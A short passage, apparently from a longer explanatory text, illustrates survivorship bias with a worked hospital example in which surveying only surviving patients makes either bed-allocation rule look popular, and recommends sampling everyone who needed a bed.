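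A hospital could produce a milder version of this by accident. Suppose it applies the bed rule on a thousand nights like the first one, then surveys the surviving patients. About 400 of the thousand younger patients who got the bed survive, as do about 100 of the thousand older patients who didn't. So 80% of those surveyed got a bed, although the hospital turned away half of the patients who needed one. If the hospital had always given the bed to the older patient, about 600 older and 100 younger patients would have survived, and 86% of those surveyed would have had a bed.

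Either survey can make its rule look popular even if nobody lies and no question is loaded. The hospital can correct for this by starting from the list of everyone who needed a bed and asking the relatives of those who died.
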